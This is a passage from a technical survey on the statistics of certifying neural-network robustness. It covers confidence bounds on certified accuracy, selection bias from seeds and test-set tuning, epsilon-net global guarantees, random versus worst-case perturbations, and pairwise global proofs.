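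When an assessor combines results from several verifiers, a false proof from any one of them enters the count. If one tool verifies an image and another finds a valid counterexample, the first tool is wrong, and the assessor should question its other proofs too.

### Stopping hopeless runs early

Each timeout uses the full time limit and yields no verdict. *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025) trains a model to predict timeouts. Every 10 seconds, the model checks features such as the gap between the two highest scores, the current bounds and the number of cases still open. If it predicts with at least 99% confidence that the verifier will not finish within 600 seconds, it stops the run and records the result as unknown.

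Stopping runs that a model predicted would time out reduced total running time by 64% on average, while producing a similar number of verdicts. König reports that, among runs that lasted beyond the first check, the model correctly predicted 85% of timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. The error rate varied widely and was 53% for one verifier on one set of problems.

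Stopping a verifier run early keeps the interval valid because the run counts as inconclusive, though this may widen the interval slightly. A prediction that a run will time out cannot replace a verdict, because the image may still be robust.

### What to fix before the run

A sound verifier's proof is valid no matter how many attempts it took. Rerunning the verifier on undecided images can therefore only raise the lower end of the interval or reduce the upper end, and the interval stays correct whenever the developer stops. With smoothing, however, every repeated attempt adds to the chance of a false certificate.

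Reruns are misleading when the developer chooses where to spend the effort. Giving one network ten hours per image and its competitor ten minutes can decide which has the higher certified accuracy. Leaving inconclusive images out of the total makes the result even easier to influence. Suppose that 60 of the 150 undecided images in the running example are robust, and the developer keeps searching for proofs but not for counterexamples. After finding all 60 proofs, the developer could report 680 of 910 images, or 74.7%, up from 72.9%. The true robust accuracy is 68.0%.

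To prevent this, the assessor and the developer should agree on the following before anyone sees a result:

- the test images and the radii;
- the time and memory allowed per image, and the hardware;
- the verifiers, their versions and settings, and the order in which they run;
- which failures qualify for another attempt, such as crashes, and how many attempts each image gets;
- the counting rule for the main result, with the number of verified, refuted and inconclusive images alongside it.

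If the time limit is too short, the developer can extend it for every undecided image of every network in the comparison and report the results under both limits.

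## From a test sample to the distribution it was drawn from

In the running example, 620 of 1,000 test images are correctly labelled and verified at an L∞ radius of 2/255. A new image almost never falls inside a region that those proofs cover, so an assessor has to use the sample to estimate what proportion of new images would be correctly labelled and verified. Another 1,000 images might have given 600 or 640.

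Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describe the same situation for ordinary software. A program is either correct or incorrect and does not wear out, but its failures occur at random because its inputs arrive at random. Similarly, once the network, radius and verifier are fixed, each image either is or isn't correctly labelled and verified, and the only randomness is in which images are sampled.

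### Two lower bounds on certified accuracy

Let c be the certified accuracy over the whole distribution, which is the probability that a randomly drawn image is correctly labelled and verified. If the n test images are independent draws from this distribution, the number that are correctly labelled and verified has a binomial distribution with parameters n and c.

The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is the value of c at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability of 5%. For 620 successes in 1,000 draws, the bound is 59.4%. If c were any lower, 620 or more successes would be even less likely.

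Hoeffding's inequality, which Mangal and colleagues name as the link between a test set and its distribution, gives a simpler formula. For k successes and an error probability δ,

c ≥ k/n − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

With δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the subtracted term is 0.039, so the bound is 58.1%. This is lower than the Clopper–Pearson bound because the inequality holds for averages of any quantity between 0 and 1 and does not use the fact that each outcome here is either a success or a failure.

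Both bounds have 95% confidence. This means that if many assessors each drew their own sample and calculated a bound, at most 5% of them would get a figure above the true c. The table shows how the bounds change with sample size when 62% of the images succeed.

| Result | Clopper–Pearson lower bound | Hoeffding lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 62 of 100 | 53.3% | 49.8% |
| 620 of 1,000 | 59.4% | 58.1% |
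| 6,200 of 10,000 | 61.2% | 60.8% |

Small samples are common when each certificate takes a lot of computation. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically evaluate smoothing methods on only 500 images, or 1% of the ImageNet validation set. A certified accuracy of 45% on 500 images has a Clopper–Pearson lower bound of about 41%.

The 59.4% is also a lower bound on robust accuracy, even if the developer reruns a sound verifier on undecided images, because the number of images proved robust cannot exceed the number that are robust in the sample. Smoothing certificates require the usual subtraction of α, which lowers the bound to 59.3% when α is 0.001.

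The 770 images that are correctly labelled and have no known counterexample give an upper bound. At 95% confidence, such images make up at most 79.2% of the distribution. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so robust accuracy over the distribution lies between 59.4% and 79.2% with at least 90% confidence. The interval for the test set alone was 62.0% to 77.0%, so most of the width comes from missing verdicts rather than sampling.

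### From certified accuracy to accuracy under attack

Mangal and colleagues prove what c implies for a classifier under attack. In their model, an image x comes from the distribution D, and an attacker adds a change δ of size at most ε. The attacker may know everything about the network, use a different rule for each image and choose δ at random. Any such attacker turns D into a new distribution D′ of altered images. The theorem assumes that the true label F\* is constant within ε of every image that D can produce. Then, for every such D′,

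certified accuracy over D ≤ accuracy over D′.

The proof starts from the accuracy over D′ and replaces it with smaller or equal quantities until it reaches the certified accuracy.

1. The accuracy over D′ is the probability that F(x + δ) = F\*(x + δ), where x comes from D and δ from the attacker.
2. Since the true label is constant within the radius, F\*(x + δ) equals F\*(x). The accuracy is therefore the probability that F(x + δ) = F\*(x).
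3. Replace the attacker's δ with the worst possible change for each x. The probability can only fall or stay the same.
4. If x is correctly labelled and verified, even the worst change leaves the answer at F(x), which equals F\*(x). The probability in step 3 is therefore at least the share of images that are correctly labelled and verified, which is c.

Step 2 uses the constant-label premise. Step 4 needs a sound verifier, because a false proof would lead to counting an image that the model misclassifies under some allowed change. The verifier does not have to be complete, since an image it fails to decide only makes c smaller.

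Mangal and colleagues also assume that images with different true labels are at least 2ε apart. None of the four steps uses this assumption, which follows from the constant-label premise for the same reason that two certified inputs with different labels must be at least 2ε apart.

If the premise fails for a share s of the images in D, accuracy under attack is still at least c − s, because at worst the classifier gets all of those images wrong. Wrongly recorded labels have a similar effect because the theorem concerns true labels, while the count of 620 uses recorded ones. If the true label varies within the radius for 2% of images and another 1% have wrong recorded labels, the bound of 59.4% falls to 56.4%.

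If the premises hold, the assessor can state with 95% confidence that accuracy is at least 59.4% under any attack limited to 2/255. The 5% chance of error covers all such attacks together, because sampling affects only the estimate of c and the rest of the argument is proved. The 770 images that survived attack support such a claim only for the attacks that were run.

The theorem assumes that x is always drawn from D, so the attacker can alter images but not choose them. An attacker who can choose the images could submit only ones from the uncertified 38%, and the theorem gives no lower bound on accuracy for those images.

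### When every test image is verified

An assessor may see a certified accuracy of 100% at a very small radius or on an easy task, although no network in the earlier table of 2026 results comes close to it. Suppose all 1,000 test images are correctly classified and verified. If the share of successes in the distribution is c, the probability of 1,000 successes is c^1000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives c = 0.05^(1/1000), or about 99.7%. At 95% confidence, up to 0.3% of new images could therefore be misclassified or unverified.

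With no failures, the upper bound is close to 3/n for small shares. It falls to 0.1% after about 3,000 successes and to one in a million after about three million. If one image fails, a bound of one in a million requires about 4.7 million images. Hoeffding's inequality is useless for such claims because its margin does not depend on how close the result is to 100%. For 1,000 successes out of 1,000, it gives a lower bound of only 96.1%, and reaching one in a million would require about 1.5 trillion successes.

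The computing time for three million certificates depends on the verifier. One computer would finish in under seven hours at the 8 milliseconds per certificate that Tobler and colleagues measured. It would need about 20 years at 3.6 minutes per image, the average the verification competition allows for a set of 100 images. The labels may be a bigger obstacle than computing time, because the assessor needs three million independently drawn images, and far fewer than one in a million can have the wrong recorded label.

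### Limits known from software reliability

Engineers ran into the same arithmetic in the early 1990s, when they tried to justify software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. They considered a program that had run for t₀ hours without a failure, and an observer with no other knowledge of it. The chance that it will run for another t hours without a failure is then

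t₀ / (t₀ + t).

For t = t₀ this probability is one half. An observer must therefore have already seen a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of a billion more. Strong prior knowledge could shorten the test, but almost all of the support for the claim would then have to come from that knowledge. To claim a median of a million hours after testing for 1,000, an observer essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins.

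Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion by counting inputs. If each input causes a failure with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A flight control system that handles ten inputs per second receives 360,000 in ten hours. If its chance of failing during those ten hours may be at most one in a billion, p can be at most about 2.8 × 10^−15. A tester running one copy at that failure rate would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years. The formula also assumes that p stays constant, and Butler and Finelli point out that a changing p would require even more testing.

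A certificate is a much stronger result than an ordinary passed test, because it covers every change within the radius. But it still counts as one success in the sample, so the same limits apply. Suppose a camera system classifies ten images per second and its network was certified on all 1,000 test images. The 0.3% that this result doesn't rule out could mean one misclassified or unverified image every 33 seconds. If the rate were one in a million, there would be one about every 28 hours. These are possible rates of images without certificate evidence, not failure rates, since an unverified image may well be robust and nobody may be attacking it.

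The number of decisions matters more than the hours of operation. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input per day could be tested to the same standard in 1.32 years, if each test took a tenth of a second. A classifier that makes a few decisions a day is therefore easier to justify than one that processes video.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on the debate after about 20 years. They wrote that they had never claimed a fixed numerical limit, because the achievable claim depends on the system and on the evidence someone can collect about it. Faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, and the main doubts had shifted to whether the test equipment worked and whether the program that judged each answer was right. They also criticised the field for not recording how often "proved" properties turned out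 to be false.

The same doubts about the verifier and the recorded labels apply to certified accuracy. A claim that the error rate is one in a million requires false proofs and wrong labels to be rarer than that, and nobody has measured such a low rate for either. A larger sample cannot help, because it would contain the same kinds of error in the same proportions.

### Samples that are not random

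The bounds assume independent draws from the distribution. The simplest way to break this assumption is to verify the first 100 images in the test file, as Le and Cao did in their study of networks trained with different random numbers. Those images are a fair sample only if the file is in random order, which the assessor would have to show.

A run of consecutive MNIST images may not contain the same mix of writers as the whole set. *Cold Case* (2019), which reconstructs how the dataset was made, explains that the underlying collection came partly from US Census Bureau employees and partly from high school students, whose writing was substantially harder to read. An assessor can easily avoid this problem by picking 100 images at random from the full test set.

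Video causes a different problem, because frames from the same scene may not be independent. Suppose that the 1,000 test images are 20 frames from each of 50 scenes, and that all the frames in a scene give the same result. The sample then contains only 50 independent outcomes. The 620 successes come from 31 scenes, and the Clopper–Pearson lower bound for 31 of 50 is about 49%, ten points lower than for 620 of 1,000. If every frame succeeds, the upper bound on the proportion that would not succeed is 5.8%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent images.

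Results on real frames from the same scene usually agree only partly, so the effective sample size is between 50 and 1,000. An assessor can avoid estimating it by picking one random frame from each of many scenes. If there are too few scenes for that, the assessor can apply Hoeffding's inequality to the 50 scene averages, because it works for any quantity between 0 and 1. In the example, it gives a lower bound of about 45%, however strongly the frames within a scene depend on each other. Both methods require the scenes to be independent draws.

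A random sample also represents only the distribution it came from, and the images met in use may come from another.

### Choosing a network or a radius on the test set

The bounds also hold only if the test results were not used to choose the network. Suppose a developer trains 30 networks, each with a true certified accuracy of 60%, and tests them on 1,000 images. Each result has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 30 results would be about 63% on average, overstating the true accuracy by about 3 points. In practice, all the networks are tested on the same images, so their errors are partly correlated and the best result is less inflated.

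Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured this effect for ordinary accuracy. They trained 36,000 models on five tasks. In each run they tried 30 random settings, selected one by its test results and another by its results on separate validation data, and compared their test accuracies. Selecting on the test set added between 0.08 and 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, depending on the type of network. On a language task with only 2,767 examples in total, it added as much as 2.81 points.

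Selecting all models on the test set instead of on validation images hardly changed their ranking. The ranking was identical on three of the five tasks, and on each of the other two, one pair of neighbouring models swapped places. The gain on CIFAR-10 disappeared on 2,000 newly collected images, where the networks selected in the two ways performed equally well to within the usual variation between runs.

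These results suggest that reusing a large test set does little harm to ordinary accuracy, but that certified accuracy is at greater risk. Assessors often verify only a few hundred images, so scores vary more by chance, and picking the best one inflates the result more. Fregonara and colleagues also used random search, in which no setting depends on earlier results, and they warn that more advanced methods could inflate results further. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* used a more advanced search that chose each new setting based on earlier scores, and tuning on the test set led to better reported results in nearly every comparison.

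If a developer fixes a list of candidate networks before seeing any results, the assessor can correct for the selection by dividing the error probability by the number of candidates. If the best of 300 networks succeeds on 620 of 1,000 test inputs, this correction lowers the Clopper–Pearson bound from 59.4% to 56.3%. The correction does not work when earlier test results determine which networks the developer trains next, because the list is then not fixed in advance.

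A fresh sample avoids the problem altogether. The developer can use the old test set in any way, as long as the final network is fixed before anyone draws the new images. Such images already exist for MNIST. The original test set had 60,000 digits, and *Cold Case* reconstructs the 50,000 that were lost.

The choice of radius needs similar care, because a developer who looks at the results for twenty radii and reports the most favourable one has also made a selection. If a method calculates a certified radius for every image, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a lower bound for the whole curve of certified accuracy against radius. The subtracted term is the same as in Hoeffding's formula. With 1,000 images, the assessor can lower the entire curve by 3.9 percentage points and read off the certified accuracy at any radius, with 95% confidence that the lowered curve is nowhere above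 the true one.

### Ten networks that differ only in their random seed

Training a network uses random numbers, for example to set its initial weights. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so runs with different seeds produce different networks from the same data and settings. If certified accuracy varies between seeds, reporting the best of several runs overstates what the training method usually achieves.

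Le and Cao trained ten networks with different seeds on each of two datasets, MNIST and a set of images of the surface of Mars labelled by whether they show frost. They used the same small four-layer design for every network and did not train any of them to be robust. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images at several L∞ radii, with a limit of five minutes per query.

They also split the 100 images into two halves and, for each network, counted the verified images in each half. A high correlation between the two counts means networks that do well on one half tend to do well on the other.

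| Dataset | Radius | Mean share verified | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.416 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.311 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 0.455 |
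| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 0.576 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.733 |

On MNIST, the best and worst networks differed by as much as 83 points. Ordinary accuracy barely varied, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars images. Part of this contrast comes from the experiment's design. Le and Cao stopped each training run once its test accuracy passed a threshold, 99.4% for MNIST and 84% for Mars, which kept the accuracies close together.

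The spread on MNIST is too large to come from the small test sample alone, since testing on 100 images would produce a standard deviation of at most about 5 points, far below the observed 28.9. Ten seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread, but if the results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation is at least 21 points with 95% confidence.

The spread looks smaller when measured in radius. Between 0.006 and 0.008, the mean share verified falls by about 30 percentage points for every 0.001. A 29-point difference between two networks therefore corresponds to roughly 0.001 in the radius they can withstand, or about 14% of 0.007. The percentages vary so much because these radii lie on the steepest part of the curve. The count also treats timeouts as failures, so some networks may be harder to verify rather than less robust.

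On the Mars images, the evidence for a large effect is weaker. At most radii, the standard deviation is between 4.9 and 6.3 points, not much more than 100 images could produce by chance. This sampling noise also helps explain the low correlations. At radius 0.0006, the correlation of 0.311 implies that about half of the variance between networks comes from which images were sampled. The correlation is also very uncertain because there are only ten networks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. Le and Cao conclude that a lucky seed may lose its advantage on new images. That is possible, but the ten networks may instead differ too little for 50 images to rank them.

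Le and Cao also compared the spread with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The two largest improvements were 9.85 and 8.5 points. The MNIST spread clearly exceeded both. For the Mars images, they tested the largest of the standard deviations at the six radii, 11.8, which was significantly above 8.5 (p = 0.046) but not above 9.85 (p = 0.17). The first result would not remain significant after correcting for the choice of the largest of six values.

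A more serious weakness of the comparison is that certified training methods may produce much more consistent networks. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* reports standard deviations of at most about 0.5 points for all its methods, though across only three seeds. Its MNIST networks reached certified accuracies of about 94% at a radius of 0.3, far beyond the radii at which Le and Cao's networks began to fail. The 28.9 points are therefore not a reliable guide to the typical uncertainty of published certified accuracies, but they do show that an assessor cannot assume the spread is small without seeing results from several seeds.

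### One fixed network or a training method

The lower bound on an existing network's certified accuracy does not depend on the results of networks trained from other seeds. If a verifier proves 54 of 100 randomly drawn images robust and the network labels them correctly, the lower bound is 45%. The images are the sample, so testing more of them gives a better bound.

A claim about the training method rests on a sample of training runs rather than test images. With ten runs, a mean of 54.3% and a standard deviation of 28.9 points, the 95% confidence interval for the method's average is about 34% to 75%, and the next network could have almost any certified accuracy. Verifying 10,000 images per network would hardly narrow the interval, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the small number of runs.

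Le and Cao advise against training many networks and keeping the one with the most certificates. They object that this tunes the seed on the test data, and that large gains from a change of seed give little reason to think the network has learned the structure of the task. The first objection rules out reporting the winner's count as an estimate for new images or as typical of the method, but a developer may still deploy the winner, as long as the assessor then estimates its certified accuracy from fresh images. On MNIST, the correlations of at least 0.966 suggest that the network with the most certificates on one half of the images is among the most robust.

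A good record of earlier training runs is also limited evidence about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in all n past projects. For an observer who knows nothing else, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If all ten seeds tried so far produced a network with the required certified accuracy, the probability that an eleventh will do so is 11/12, about 92%.

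## Sampling methods that claim robustness over the whole input distribution

Several research groups use local checks at sampled inputs to claim "global" robustness. In these methods, "global" can mean that robustness holds for all but a small share of randomly drawn inputs, or only for most random perturbations of most inputs, although the word suggests that it holds for every input.

Taken literally, global robustness requires any two inputs within the radius of each other to get the same label. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) explain in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that no useful classifier can do this, because two inputs on either side of the boundary between labels can be arbitrarily close together. Researchers therefore often require robustness only where the classifier's confidence is high, since inputs near a boundary tend to have low confidence.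 Confidence here comes from softmax, which turns the scores for all labels into positive numbers that add up to 1, but these numbers are not measured probabilities of being right.

### Epsilon-nets

In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) developed a sampling method with a precise guarantee. The method reduces each input to the classifier's confidence and the distance to the nearest input with a different label. A program that they call a local robustness oracle, which can be a verifier or an attack, supplies the distance.

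For a given radius r and confidence level κ, an input is fragile if the classifier's confidence is at least κ but the distance to a different label is below r. On a chart with distance on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis, the fragile inputs lie in the corner region above and to the left of (r, κ).

An epsilon-net is a finite sample with at least one point in every corner region whose probability is at least a chosen value γ. This value is usually written ε, but here ε already stands for a radius. If an epsilon-net contains no fragile inputs for a given r and κ, the probability of drawing a fragile input is below γ.

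The theorem uses γ, an error probability δ and a minimum share p, all below one half. If the sample consists of enough independent draws from the distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds for every radius r and for every confidence level κ up to a limit:

if the sample contains no fragile input for r and κ, then Pr(distance < r | confidence ≥ κ) < γ/p.

The limit on κ prevents empty claims. A classifier that almost never reaches a confidence of 0.9999 has few fragile inputs at that level, however unstable it is. The method therefore uses the sample to find a confidence level that the classifier exceeds on at least a proportion p of all inputs, and the robustness claim doesn't extend to higher levels.

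The probability of 1 − δ covers all choices of r and κ together, so an assessor can choose them after looking at the sample. But the guarantee for each choice is still a probability over new inputs, so some confident inputs may be fragile, as long as they make up less than γ/p of the inputs at that confidence.

The required sample size is the smallest n that satisfies

n ≥ (2 / (γ ln 2)) × (ln(2/δ) + 2 ln(2n) − ln(1 − e^(−nγ/8))).

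For γ = 0.0025, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the required sample size is 31,635 inputs. Suppose that every sampled input with a confidence of at least 0.9 has a distance of at least 0.02, and that 0.9 is no higher than the 29,488th-lowest confidence in the sample. An assessor can then state with 99% confidence that fewer than 5% of new inputs with a confidence of at least 0.9 have a distance below 0.02. If half of all inputs reach a confidence of 0.9, the bound falls to 0.25% / 50% = 0.5%. Reducing γ to 0.0001 and p to 0.01 lowers the original 5% bound to 1%, but requires 989,534 inputs.

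For a single new input, the assessor can look up the smallest distance found in the sample at the same or a higher confidence. These smallest distances form a staircase when plotted against confidence. The probability that a new input's distance is smaller than the value looked up for it is less than γ times the number of steps. With 15 steps and γ at 0.0025, the probability is less than 3.75%.

### Why the number of pixels does not matter

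The formula for n depends on the corner regions only through their VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the regions can pick out every subset. For these regions it is 2, the number in front of ln(2n). If one point has both a larger distance and a higher confidence than another, some region contains both, some region contains neither, and each point has a region that contains it alone. The regions cannot pick out every subset of three points, because any region that contains the least confident point and the point with the largest distance also contains the third.

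The formula does not include the number of pixels, the number of labels or the size of the network, because the method reduces each input to two numbers. A binomial bound has the same advantage, since it reduces each input to a success or a failure. Each local check still takes longer on a larger network. At the verification competition's 3.6 minutes per check, 31,635 checks would take 79 days on one computer.

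### What an epsilon-net adds to a binomial bound

The main addition is that the assessor can choose the confidence level after seeing the sample. If the assessor fixes one level κ in advance, 2,117 inputs are enough for the same γ and the same share of the error probability. The radius r can still be the smallest distance in the sample. For a fixed κ, the set of fragile inputs only grows as r increases, so the bound can fail only if the sample misses a particular set of probability γ, which happens with probability (1 − γ)^n.

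An assessor who wants 100 confidence levels can divide the error probability among them, which raises the sample size to 3,957, an eighth of 31,635. The larger sample is needed only if the confidence level has to stay open until the end.

A binomial bound also allows failures in the sample, such as the 380 in the running example. The epsilon-net theorem applies only to choices of r and κ for which the sample contains no fragile inputs, so a single confident image with a very close counterexample reduces the radius for its own confidence level and every lower one.

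Unlike certified accuracy, the theorem takes no account of true labels, so the classifier that always answers "cat" would pass at any radius.

### Incomplete verifiers and attacks as oracles

The theorem holds for whatever distance the oracle returns, so its meaning depends on the oracle. A sound but incomplete verifier returns a proven lower bound on the true distance. If fewer than 5% of new inputs have a proven distance below 0.02, then fewer than 5% also have a true distance below 0.02. Loose bounds and timeouts make the reported radius smaller, but the guarantee remains valid for worst-case perturbations.

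An attack can overestimate the distance to the nearest counterexample, because there may be a closer one that it did not find. When the distances come from an attack, the theorem guarantees only that the same attack, with the same settings, would rarely find a counterexample within r of a new input. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of how often this attack succeeds, but no information about better attacks.

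### The experiments

Blohm and colleagues trained 40 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, half normally and half adversarially. Their two main oracles were the incomplete verifier auto_LiRPA and the projected gradient descent attack.

| Network | Parameters | Oracle | Runs consistent with the guarantee | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 39,000 | Verifier | 50 of 50 | 8 |
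| MNIST, convolutional | 1.7 million | Verifier | 28 of 30 | about 245 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 39,000 | Attack | 44 of 50 | under 1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 272,000 | Attack | 42 of 50 | 5 to 133 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 9.5 million | Attack | 47 of 50 | 39 to 308 |

Each run calculated the staircase from one sample and compared it with 10,000 test images. Of 230 runs, 211 were consistent with the guarantee. The two verifier runs counted as failures were probably consistent too. The team allowed 10 exceptions for each step of the staircase, but their own formula gives a limit of 0.0025 × 10,000 = 25, and both runs were within it.

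With the attack, 17 of 150 runs (11%) failed, although δ was 1%. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because at the highest confidence levels the comparison rests on about 100 test images, so two exceptions are enough to exceed the 1% limit. Five of the six failures for the fully connected network came from a single split of the data, which suggests that the sample did not represent the test images well.

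The team did not have a million real images to sample. They added Gaussian noise to images held out from training and treated the results as independent draws from the data distribution. They also prove what happens when the sample comes from a different distribution. Let Λ be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The bound then rises from γ/p to

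(γ + Λ) / (p − Λ).

When γ is 0.0001 and p is 0.01, a distance of 0.001 raises the bound from 1% to 12%, and a distance of 0.005 makes the bound useless. Nobody has shown that noisy copies of held-out images are that close to real new images, so the test results are better evidence for these networks than the theorem.

With the attack, the test could not detect counterexamples that the attack always misses, because the same attack measured the distances in both the sample and the test images. The largest network was tested only in this way. The method runs on networks too large for most verifiers, but at that size it gives no guarantee against the worst perturbation.

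### Random perturbations and the worst one

Many other methods use random sampling instead of searching for the worst perturbation. Suppose a classifier labels an image "day" if its 3,072 values average more than 0.5, and "night" otherwise. One image averages 0.501, and none of its values is near 0 or 1.

If each value changes independently by a random amount of up to 8/255, or 0.031, the changes mostly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the average is only about 0.0003. The label stays "day" for about 99.9% of such perturbations. But darkening every value by slightly more than 0.001 changes the label to "night", and the radius allows a change 31 times as large.

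More random tests would not solve the problem. If the average were 0.502, only about one random perturbation in two billion would change the label, but darkening every value by just over 0.002 would still change it. The image is robust to every perturbation within the radius only if its average is above 0.531.

Random perturbations are a reasonable model of sensor noise. *PROVEN* (2018) argues that worst-case certification can be too conservative when we know something about how perturbations arise. But an attacker has no reason to choose perturbations at random, so a high score on random perturbations is not evidence that a model withstands the darkening attack.

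### Random inputs with random perturbations

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) samples both the inputs and the perturbations. The inputs are handwritten characters that a probabilistic program generates through a series of random choices. An input counts as robust if at most a share t of the random perturbations within the radius change its label.

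Ordinary sampling cannot measure very small values of t. With 100,000 perturbations per image, it found no violations when they were as rare as one in ten billion. The team therefore used multi-level splitting, which starts with 200 random perturbations, keeps the 10% that come closest to changing the label, makes varied copies of them and repeats. Each round reaches perturbations about ten times rarer, so 15 rounds reach a probability of about 10^−15.

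With 800 generated characters, the estimated share of robust inputs was 95.0% for t = 10^−5, 86.4% for t = 10^−10 and 73.5% for t = 10^−15. The share robust to the worst perturbation corresponds to t = 0 and can only be lower, possibly much lower. In the day-and-night example, any image with an average above 0.5026 would meet a limit of 10^−15, but robustness to the worst case requires a much higher average, 0.531.

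The team presents its result as an estimate that is probably within a stated error. That error accounts for the random choice of the 800 characters. But the program ran multi-level splitting on only 60 of them and used regression to predict the results for the other 740, which adds an error that the sampling formula does not include. The result also holds only for characters from this generator.

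In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) propose a simpler quantity, "tower robustness", which is the probability that the classifier correctly labels a random perturbation of a random input. Certified accuracy estimates a lower bound on tower robustness, because an image that is correctly labelled and verified stays correct under every perturbation, including random ones. In the running example, the lower bound on the test set is 62%, but the true value may be close to the clean accuracy of 94%.

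On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they report a lower bound above 90% for their best network. Bartoldson and colleagues' network kept 73.71% accuracy under attack at the same radius. An assessor cannot conclude that the first network is more robust, because the first figure is for random perturbations and the second is for deliberately chosen ones.

Their bound requires a separate statistical test for each image, of whether at most a share κ of perturbations cause errors, with error probability α. If a share P of the images pass, tower robustness is at least

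(1 − κ)(P − α) / (1 + α).

Even if every image passes, the bound cannot exceed 73.6% when κ and α are both 0.1, though it can reach 97.0% when both are 0.01. A more direct method is to draw one random perturbation for each test image and count the correct answers. If 9,500 of 10,000 are correct, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is 94.6%.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a related method for AI regulation. The method draws random inputs from one output category, calculates a probabilistic robustness score for each and averages the scores. An average of 99% could mean that every input fails for 1% of perturbations or that one input in a hundred always fails, a difference that would probably matter to regulators.

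### Verified regions and generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits how far a network's true error rate can exceed its error rate on a test set. In *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, Walker and Lomuscio (2024) ask how much such a bound improves if a verifier has proved that the network makes no errors in some region. Only the new inputs are random in this approach.

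The improvement depends on the probability that a new input falls inside the region. For 100 test inputs and a test error of 5%, they calculate that a region containing 21% of the distribution would reduce the chance that the bound is wrong from 5% to 2.5%. To estimate how much of the distribution a region contains, they suggest drawing fresh inputs, counting how many fall inside and calculating a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the proportion.

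New images practically never fall inside the small regions around test images, so for an image classifier that count would almost always be zero and the generalisation bound would not improve. The approach also needs the constant-label premise. Walker and Lomuscio leave practical use to future work.

They start from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the true error in this example at 17.2%. The Clopper–Pearson bound for the same five errors in 100 is 10.2%. An assessor therefore gains more from switching to Clopper–Pearson than from adding verified regions.

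### Proofs for every pair of inputs

A deterministic global proof uses no sampling and covers every pair of inputs in a box, which sets a lowest and a highest value for each input variable. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) checks that if the classifier labels x with confidence above τ, it gives the same label to every input within the radius of x.

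Athavale and colleagues add a weaker version that applies only when the confidence is above τ for both inputs. Suppose a small change turns a picture labelled "dog" with 95% confidence into one labelled "cat" with 60% confidence. At τ = 0.8, this violates the stronger version but not the weaker one. The weaker version is enough for a system that rejects every answer with confidence below 0.8.

Their tool, TwoSafe, follows two inputs through the network together and tracks the difference between them. For one variable between 0 and 1 and a radius of 0.1, it writes the inputs as

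x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

where a, b and c each run from −1 to 1. The shared term keeps the two inputs close together, and the separate terms let them differ by up to 0.1. If the resulting bounds are too loose, the tool splits the ranges of a, b or c. Simply cutting the box in two would lose the pairs with one input on each side of the cut.

The table shows results with a two-hour limit.

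| Task | Inputs | ReLU units | Radius | τ | x confident | Both confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Proved in 1.5 s | Proved in 2 s |
| Classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timeout | Proved in 58 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | Proved in 6,742 s | Proved in 6,355 s |
| Recognising activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Proved in 1.4 s | Proved in 11 s |
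| Recognising activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timeout | Proved in 11 s |
| Recognising activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Refuted in 11 s |

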